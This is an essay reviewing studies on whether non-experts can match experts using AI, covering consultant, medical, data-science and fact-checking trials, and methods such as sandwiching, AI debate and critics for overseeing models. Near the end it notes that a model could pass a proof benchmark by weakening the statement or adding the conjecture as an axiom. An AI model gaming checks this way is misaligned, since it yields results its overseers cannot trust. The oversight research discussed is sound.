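*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, a follow-up by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, tested BCG consultants outside their field in spring 2024. The study enrolled 986 consultants and analysed the 487 who finished. Half of those enrolled got GPT-4 and training in how to use it for technical problems. The others got training in Google and the websites that programmers usually consult. Each person did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without help.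 For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and merge data | 63 points below the data scientists | 14 points below |
| Understanding and checking statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Building a model to predict football results | 43 points below | 26 points below |

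The coding result was statistically indistinguishable from the data scientists' average, while the statistics and prediction results were clearly lower. Consultants who could already code did better. With ChatGPT, they scored within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics but 20 points behind on prediction. These figures compare non-experts using AI with experts who had none. Data scientists might also have scored higher with ChatGPT, and the size of that gain would matter to an employer deciding who should do the work.

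Both BCG experiments included tasks that GPT-4 failed on its own, yet AI lowered accuracy in one and raised scores in the other. The likeliest explanation is that the consultants' unaided performance differed. Working alone, they answered the brand question correctly 84.5% of the time, so following a bad answer could greatly reduce their accuracy. They were much weaker at data science, so even a flawed assistant could help them. AI can therefore greatly improve a non-expert's work and still leave it too unreliable to use, as with the football model.

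Wiles and colleagues then asked everyone five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. The people who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The results fit that comparison, but the researchers did not ask anyone to repeat a task without AI. The quiz shows that the consultants hadn't picked up the underlying concepts in about three hours of work, but not what months of practice would do. ChatGPT users also ended up too confident in the model. They rated its chance of answering questions it could not answer 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did.

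### The GenAI wall

The consultants were all in one occupation, so their experiment could not show whether some outsiders do better than others. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at IG, a British online trading company, where 78 participants had to outline an article for the company's website and then write it. The participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists who did related work, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 2026). The researchers gave some people in each group the company's own AI tools, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. The average grades below come from Rand and from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

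| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, both the marketing and technology specialists matched the analysts at outlining. On writing, AI brought the marketing specialists level with the analysts but had no measurable effect on the technology specialists, who scored about 3.4 with or without it. (The two accounts differ on the score with AI, giving 3.38 and 3.42.) The researchers call this limit the "GenAI wall" and say it depends on "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's expertise is from what the task requires.

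*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), by two of the people involved in the research, explains the failure. Marketing specialists could tell which parts of the AI's draft were good. Technology specialists edited it as if it were technical documentation, cutting the "marketing spin" and the invitations to become a customer, and leaving the article too short for search engines. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" According to Harvard Business Review, however, many technology specialists simply pasted in the AI's text. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about work, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If so, their grades mostly measured the quality of the tool's writing. Grading the AI's unedited article alongside theirs would show whether their edits did harm.

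The evidence for the wall is weaker than the name suggests. If half the web analysts had AI, each condition had only about six of them, so "level with the analysts" could hide a real difference. The half-point gap for the technology specialists is more convincing, because there were 40 of them and there is a reason for it in the interviews. But some of their mistakes were departures from house style. Cutting the sales talk from a report on drug trials would probably improve it, so the wall may be in a different place for work whose quality depends on accuracy.

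### Education and skill with AI

A person can also be far from a task because they have less schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentine adults in autumn 2025 and gave half of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report with a figure and a table, diagnose the problem and propose a solution.

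Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or college course scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less education. With AI, the gap fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. The less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the better educated group by 0.83. With AI, the less educated group scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the better educated group did without it.

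GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and it might favour AI-written text. But two economics students who marked a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave similar scores. About 13% of the people who were not supposed to use AI seem to have done so, so the true effect may be larger than measured.

This trial partly supports Autor's optimism, because AI made up for much of the difference in general skills such as reading data and writing clearly. But the researchers deliberately chose a task that needed no knowledge of any field, and they loaded the whole report into the assistant beforehand. Participants did not have to find evidence or notice that something was missing, the steps where a non-expert in a real field would be most likely to struggle.

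The trial also qualifies the exoskeleton result. The researchers took the assistant away and asked participants about the problem. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not (0.17 standard deviations). They understood that particular problem a little better, whereas Wiles and colleagues had asked about general concepts.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. On an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 and the other group scored 0.48. But 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT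 group. The exam scores cover only those who stayed, so the true benefit is larger if the least able students left, and smaller if the busiest and most able did.

How much students gained from ChatGPT depended on what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the skill of writing good prompts and of filtering and checking the answers. It did not detectably depend on their grades or prior knowledge of the topic. Beginners gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill. That would be good news for non-experts, since learning to use AI well is quicker than learning a profession, but the measure of this skill is doubtful. The paper describes it in one place as self-assessed and in another as inferred by the researchers from behaviour. The topic was also language models, so students who were good at using them may have started with an advantage that would not carry over to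 law or medicine.

Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received a list of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 0.45, compared with 0.38 for beginners who had ChatGPT alone. Another set of beginners had to study for an extra hour a day and scored 0.37. The list seemed to help people most if they had little skill in using AI. With so few people in each subgroup, the benefit was not significant at the usual level (p was between 0.05 and 0.10), but it makes sense that the list would help beginners who don't know what to ask.

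### Novices in a laboratory

In the trials so far, people produced text or code, which AI also produces. But participants had to do physical work in the laboratory trial whose outcome virologists overestimated more than superforecasters did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which followed 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in summer 2025. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other could use only the internet.

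Only four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but the trial provides no evidence that the models made novices into competent laboratory workers.

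### The public and medical questions

The largest gap between an AI model and the people using it comes from a trial that required no physical skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a course of action and list the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

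When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as the group without chatbots, but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high without a chatbot, so if chatbot users named one in a third of their answers, the other group would have done so in nearly half.

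Bean and colleagues read the conversations and found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of them, compared with 95% when working alone, because people often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations they examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added more symptoms.

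People then lost about as much again by not using what the chatbot told them. On average, a conversation contained 2.2 suggested conditions, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance. The models' answers were also part of the problem. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

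The 94.9% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. They received complete descriptions in which doctors had already chosen which symptoms to mention, and that choice is a large part of a doctor's skill. A patient at home has no such description. The comparison shows that a model's test scores are a poor guide to what people will achieve with it. It doesn't show that patients would be better off leaving everything to the AI, because somebody still has to describe the symptoms. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, and these did better than the real people.

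Medical training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

In *Expertise elevates AI usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and Brinkmann (2025) asked professional artists and lay people to copy pictures and to come up with original ones using an AI image generator. The artists did better on both tasks, but the lay people were "only a small step behind". GPT-4o working by itself did as well as the people or better in some cases, but it did not beat the best of them.

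### What separates gains from failures?

A little algebra makes it easier to see when a person improves on the AI. Suppose the AI's answer is right with probability *p*. The person changes a share *a* of the right answers into wrong ones, and puts right a share *c* of the wrong ones. The final answer is then right with probability

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)c

The person helps only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pa*, where *p* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and *a* is the share of its right answers the person spoils. Suppose the person spoils 5% of the right answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they break even by correcting 7.5% of its mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to correct 95% of its mistakes to break even. As models improve, non-experts should therefore get better results but contribute less to them,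 and they can more easily make the results worse by changing the AI's answers.

Distance from the field affects both *a* and *c*. GPT-4's answer to the brand question was wrong, so *p* was close to zero and AI users' accuracy was roughly *c*. Consultants in their own line of work thus answered correctly despite the model's mistake 60 to 70% of the time, and someone who knew nothing about business would presumably have done so less often. The technology specialists at IG could not tell good marketing from bad, so if the account of their edits is right, their *a* was high.

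The type of task matters because people can spot errors in some tasks without knowing the field. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, which may be why the consultants gained most on coding. Anyone can compare an outline with the template it follows. But a weak forecasting model still produces plausible numbers, and a list of possible illnesses doesn't show a patient which one to take seriously.

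*p* depends on the person as well as the model. In the medical trial, it fell from 95% to about 70% because people didn't describe the situation fully. The Argentine trial avoided this by loading the report into the assistant, and its participants did well. A non-expert's result may therefore depend largely on whether someone who understands the problem has already assembled the evidence.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI in university teaching, offers another explanation for the mixed findings in this literature. AI narrowed gaps between workers when it supplied expertise that the weaker ones lacked, or when its output was reliably good. In one company, for instance, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support agents passed their methods on to beginners. AI did harm or widened gaps when users had to decide for themselves what to accept. For example,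 Cruces and colleagues report that when small-business owners in Kenya got open-ended advice from a chatbot, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost, with no significant average effect.

This fits the medical trial and the IG articles well. It fits the data-science trial less well, because the consultants gained a great deal even though they also had to decide what to accept from a model that could not solve the problems. They started from a low level, and the coding task let them see at least some of their mistakes.

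### What newer models may have changed

Most of these trials used models that are now one to three years old, and the strongest current models are much better. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. A current model would probably notice the decisive details in the interview notes on the brand question, and could do much of the data cleaning that GPT-4 failed at. These specific failures are therefore poor evidence of AI's limits today.

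If an AI's unedited article is now as good as one by IG's web analysts, a software developer can match them by using it unchanged. That would let more people produce expert work, but it would hardly use their own complementary knowledge. The tasks the AI still fails at would be harder, and a non-expert would be even less likely to notice the failures.

The medical result is less likely to disappear just because models know more, since they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full description. A chatbot could help by asking about missing symptoms, giving fewer wrong suggestions and making the urgent suggestion hard to overlook. Newer models may well do this better, but Bean and colleagues' results suggest that only a trial with real people would show whether they do.

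## Why do non-experts miss errors in AI-assisted analysis, and what helps them catch them?

People improve on an AI model's answers only if they notice and correct more mistakes than they introduce. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Over-reliance can come from too much trust, but also from error or a wish to avoid responsibility.

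Ma and colleagues found that trust in an AI agent was associated with confidence rather than better work. They also recorded how their 20 participants missed a serious error known as label leakage.

### Label leakage

An analyst who wants to predict which employees will leave a company usually has old records with a column showing who left, which data scientists call the label. A model learns which patterns in the other columns go with the label. Label leakage occurs when the model's input includes the information that defines the label.

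Suppose a company has data on the meetings, emails and working hours of 1,000 employees but no record of who left. An analyst guesses that people withdraw before they resign, and so labels the 100 employees with fewer than five meetings a week as "leavers". The analyst then trains a model to predict the leavers from all the data, including the number of meetings. The model gets every case right, but only because it has learned the analyst's own five-meeting rule.

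Suppose 50 people left, and only 8 of them had few meetings. The model wrongly flags 92 people and misses 42 who left, so it makes 134 mistakes. Someone who predicted that nobody would leave would make 50 mistakes.

The usual test, which uses cases kept out of the model's training, doesn't help here because the same rule labeled those cases, counting people with few meetings as leaving. The main warning sign is a score that is too good, and finding the cause requires asking where the labels came from. Removing the number of meetings from the inputs would end the leakage, but the model would still predict who has few meetings, not who leaves. A sound analysis would also have to say that nobody can check the model's predictions until the company records departures.

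### Twenty professionals and a missing label

Ma and colleagues used a task from a large American software company's hiring process for data scientists. Job candidates had several days and no AI, while the study's participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had to build a first version of a model that predicts which employees leave and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The written instructions stated that the data did not show who had left. The researchers had checked beforehand that the agent, given only the instructions, would build a label from the same columns it then used for prediction and report an accuracy of about 90% or more.

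The researchers used participants' ratings of their own data-science skills to divide them into eight experts and twelve novices. The novices were designers, product managers or software engineers.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all the code and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
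| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Recognised the leakage or deliberately avoided it | 2 of 8 | 0 of 12 |

Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 had label leakage, and none of the people who made those 11 noticed. Anyone who had noticed would probably have fixed it, so a better measure of awareness is how many of the 20 participants recognised the problem. Only two did, both data scientists. Two novices had models without leakage, but neither seems to have known to avoid it.

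The novices' notebooks were more complete than the experts' but somewhat less valid. Novices more often pasted the instructions into the agent, let it choose the method and skimmed the result. Participants who made more of the decisions themselves tended to understand their work better (correlation 0.73) but finish less of it (−0.59). Two designers produced complete notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about them afterwards.

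Expertise did not protect people who delegated heavily. One expert handed the task to three more agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time to review the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding.

Careful reading did not make up for missing knowledge either. One designer, who found the agent's output hard to follow, said that she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Her notebook scored 38% for validity, the same as the notebook of another designer who read most of the agent's responses aloud.

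In a separate exercise without AI, the participants looked for flaws in a finished notebook on a related question. Most of them caught flaws that were visible in the text, and 70% objected that the analysis had left out people who did not use the tool under study. But nobody, including the data scientists, noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the results showed correlations of almost zero, such as −0.005. Finding that flaw required comparing the text with the numbers.

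Two novices had AI check the work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Neither learned about the leakage. The question about requirements concerned completeness, so a truthful answer could easily have left the flaw out. But a more specific question isn't always enough. Ma and colleagues had a newer OpenAI model draft the grades, using a marking scheme that included an item on label leakage. Two human experts had to correct 15 of the 160 scores, mostly on that item, because the model sometimes missed the leakage.

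Novices also tended to overestimate their part in AI-assisted work. Seven of the twelve were less involved in the task than they had said they usually were, and none were more involved. The task was unfamiliar, which may explain part of the gap.

All the participants worked for one company, did one task with one agent and had little time. With only 15 trained models, the true rate of leakage under these conditions could be anywhere from about 48% to 89%, and the nine-point difference in validity could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose a task they knew would trigger the error, so the study does not show how often leakage occurs in ordinary work.

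### Warnings and rewards are not enough

People might catch more errors if they were warned about them and paid to find them. Virk and Liu (2025) tried both in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They showed eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales to ten marketing and sales staff, none with professional experience in programming or data science. The researchers made sure that the plain-language explanations matched the code. Each task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who found the most errors would earn $6 on top of the basic $8.

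The participants found some flaws, including technical ones, but they didn't find any flaw consistently, and all of them missed flaws that could have led to a bad decision. When the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. When the task was to maximise sales, the AI considered only spending levels the company had already tried, and nobody objected.

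These people knew marketing, yet most of them missed that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales. They seem to have had trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. Some of their criticisms were also wrong. One participant wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

People may also delegate most where they are least able to check. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student describes using AI for the parts of a project that were new to them. The AI changed so much at once that the student couldn't tell whether it was "on the right track", and the program never worked as intended. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when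 the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable system.

### Clearer explanations and better questions

Virk and Liu then tested two changes to the explanations on 18 new participants. They divided each explanation into marked steps, and in half the cases also listed two alternatives for every step. With steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the original survey. With steps and alternatives, four of nine noticed. Participants struggled to judge the alternatives, which were often technical.

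On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found by far the most flaws, though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Seeing them may have made people think harder about the whole analysis. The evidence is tentative because only nine people saw each version, but dividing an explanation into steps takes almost no effort.

"Cognitive forcing" refers to prompts or rules that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as requiring them to decide for themselves first. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that such measures reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less. The choice of prompt seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts for people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People missed the fewest errors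 when the prompt drew attention to the plan's assumptions and the most when it asked "what if" questions, a statistically significant but modest difference. A question about assumptions would suit the attrition task well, because the decisive assumption there was that the invented label stood for real departures.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show people less of the AI's answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences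 and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine forms of AI help on the difficult sentences, and only one clearly beat working without help. It showed search results and quotations from sources, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, and it raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People shown this evidence did better than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

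Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than without help when it was wrong, even though they had seen repeated warnings that its information could be misleading. As a result, overall accuracy hardly changed.

When human raters' only help was evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many raters returned for later rounds. By the last round, unassisted raters were much better at the task, and their combined accuracy with the AI reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The help that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they learn.

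A quotation often shows whether a single factual sentence is correct. In the attrition task, the equivalent evidence would be a list of the columns that define the label beside a list of the columns the model uses. A designer who saw both lists could notice the overlap without knowing any statistics, though nobody has tested this.

### A set protocol for pairs

A structured process for using AI might help people find errors by making them talk through the work together. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested one with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, though they measured the quality of documents rather than how many errors people caught. Pairs of employees, all with access to Microsoft's Copilot, had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their own part of the business. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to meet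 by video, discuss the plan, and then have Copilot draft it from a transcript of the conversation.

The protocol pairs did worse than the pairs that worked freely. Only 71 of the 97 protocol pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 that worked freely. The protocol pairs' average score was 10.68 out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others.

Several weaknesses make the gap hard to interpret. The free pairs all worked in the morning and the protocol pairs in the afternoon, but tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were nearly three times the largest found in earlier research. An AI model graded the documents and tended to score longer ones higher, and the protocol pairs wrote less. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. Technical problems also kept many pairs from following the protocol. Of the 62 protocol pairs whose working methods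 the researchers could classify, 23 never met and only 22 used Copilot together as instructed. Those 22 averaged 12.5, which was below the free pairs' average.

The result is a good reason to test a procedure before requiring it, but it doesn't show that procedures in general are harmful. With this one, partners spent much of a short session coordinating, and Copilot had to write from a conversation without background information on the company. The partners also usually came from the same part of the business, so they had less to teach each other than a designer and a statistician would.

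The same employees then worked alone on a second document. Beforehand, the former protocol group had training that presented AI as a "thought partner" rather than a tool. They averaged 18.1 out of 20, compared with 17.3 after ordinary Copilot training, a difference that could be due to chance. Because 68% of the documents got full marks, the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

### Material that an expert has checked

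An organisation can also have an expert check AI-written material before anyone uses it. *Verified, not generated* uses the term "judgement burden" for the knowledge and effort people need to tell good AI output from bad. People who know least about a subject find this hardest, so having an expert do it should help them most.

*Verified, not generated* tests this idea on a first-year economics course at a British university. In one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides based on the lecturer's documents. A named tutor had checked everything against the course material and revised or regenerated whatever was vague or didn't fit. The first drafts were not good enough to release without this work.

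Marks in that half rose by an average of 2.34 out of 50 from the year before, relative to the change in the other half. The share of students below the mark for an upper-second-class degree, which many employers require, fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. This fits the theory, but no group received the same material unchecked, so some or all of the gain may have come from having extra study material rather than from the checking. Students may also have moved revision time to the half with new resources.

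Expert checking works best for material that many people will use, because one tutor can check it for a whole class. Most AI-assisted analysis answers a new question for one person or team, so an expert would have to check each piece. That may still take less of the expert's time than doing the analysis, but the non-expert would still depend on an expert.

### A second model as critic

A second AI model can look for errors at almost no cost. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting passages. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about $0.30 a paper, and the worst, a commercial reviewing service, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models. Unlike forecasting models, which tend to share their mistakes,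 these reviewers overlooked different errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Virk and Liu's participants were also better at noticing mistakes than omissions. A person or model can find a wrong statement by reading closely, but has to know what should be there to notice that something is missing.

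A non-expert would also have to decide which criticisms to believe. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each of the ten papers, 512 in all, and identified only 71 of the planted errors. Some of the other comments will have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. The eleven systems in the ranking made about 3,600 comments in total, many presumably duplicates. Another AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

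A critic's usefulness depends on who reads the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with AI models in place of people. A strong model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairs of models, the criticism clearly helped, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. In the other two pairs, judges did much less checking of their own once there was a critic. Letting the solver and critic reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from one independent criticism.

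If people behave similarly, a second model would help non-experts most where they can test what it tells them. Almost nobody noticed that the label was built from the meeting counts, but a careful reader who was told so could check the code or ask a colleague. Where software can settle the question, as a proof checker does in mathematics, the reader does not have to judge the criticism.

### Sandwiching

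A "sandwiching" experiment tests whether AI help can raise non-experts to the level of experts. Cotra proposed the method in 2021, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it. Non-experts use some technique to supervise an AI model on a task they can't do or judge on their own. Experts, who can judge the result reliably, then provide the standard. The closer the non-experts come to that standard, the better the technique works.

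In the first well-known test, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Their explanation for part of the gain is that many people may have simply answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and a person is sure of 30% of the answers. Copying the model on the other 70% gives 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, which is higher than either figure, even though the person caught no errors by questioning the model. This advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

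Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants got four questions with two possible answers, and the AI model's initial answer was right on exactly three. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its initial answers. Offering some of them a bonus for questioning the model well made no detectable difference.

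Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but also made them less willing to follow it when it was right and less accurate in the probabilities they gave. In a second experiment, people could research a more capable model's answers online. They became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong, and guidance from the model on how to check its claims brought no overall benefit.

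Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute if the two models were equally capable.

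Early experiments with debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The debaters there could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Later work with AI judges found no consistent advantage for debate when the judge had all the information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

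Two recent studies tested debate on people who lacked expertise or had strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease and half were sceptical. Carro and colleagues used ten little-known developments in science and technology, and chose participants so that about half began with a wrong belief about the topic. Their experiments had 507 participants in total.

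| Share of correct judgements | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved judgements in both experiments, but consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 study, debate also made people's confidence more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 (lower is better). Among people with mainstream views, consultancy turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

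This comparison makes debate look better than it is, however, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges had little to gain from believing such an adviser, and real AI systems are right much more often. In the newer experiment, the debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Its final score corresponds to 53 of 92 people, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 47%, so these judges may have done no better than chance.

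Other results help show when to trust a judge's verdict. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the sample. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, the best result for human judges. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters did no better with a one-round debate than with no help, and they may have ignored the debate.

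AI judges don't gain reliably from debate either. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. Human non-experts might also find it easier to follow steps that both models agree on, but the published comparison included only AI judges.

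People would have answered Carro and colleagues' questions much more accurately by asking a model directly than by judging a debate. The five commercial models that served as judges chose the right statement 85 to 93% of the time without any debate, while people chose it 57.6% of the time after one. Debate is meant for cases where a person can't safely take a model's word. Label leakage is such a case, because the agent made the error by default and a newer model sometimes overlooked it. But judges in these debates chose between two short statements, one of which was true, whereas a person checking a whole analysis doesn't know in advance which of its many steps is in dispute.

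## Can people do sound research with AI in a field they were not trained in?

A person who cannot judge an AI model's answer can still rely on it if there is an easy test that doesn't depend on their judgement. Forecasts can be tested this way once they resolve, because the event either happened or didn't. Research fields differ a great deal in how easily their results can be tested. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some disciplines more than others, depending on how well each can remove the bottleneck of validating results, and that formal and theoretical subjects may gain first. Ease of checking should matter even more for non-experts, because specialists can fall back on their own knowledge when there is no test.

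### What a proof checker guarantees

Research is easiest to check in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write a mathematical claim as a formal statement and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the argument or know anything about its author.

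Whoever submits a proof must not be able to change the statement being proved. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, Epoch AI keeps its own copy of each statement. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement from a permitted list of axioms. Otherwise a model could weaken the statement, or add the conjecture itself as an axiom and prove it in one line.

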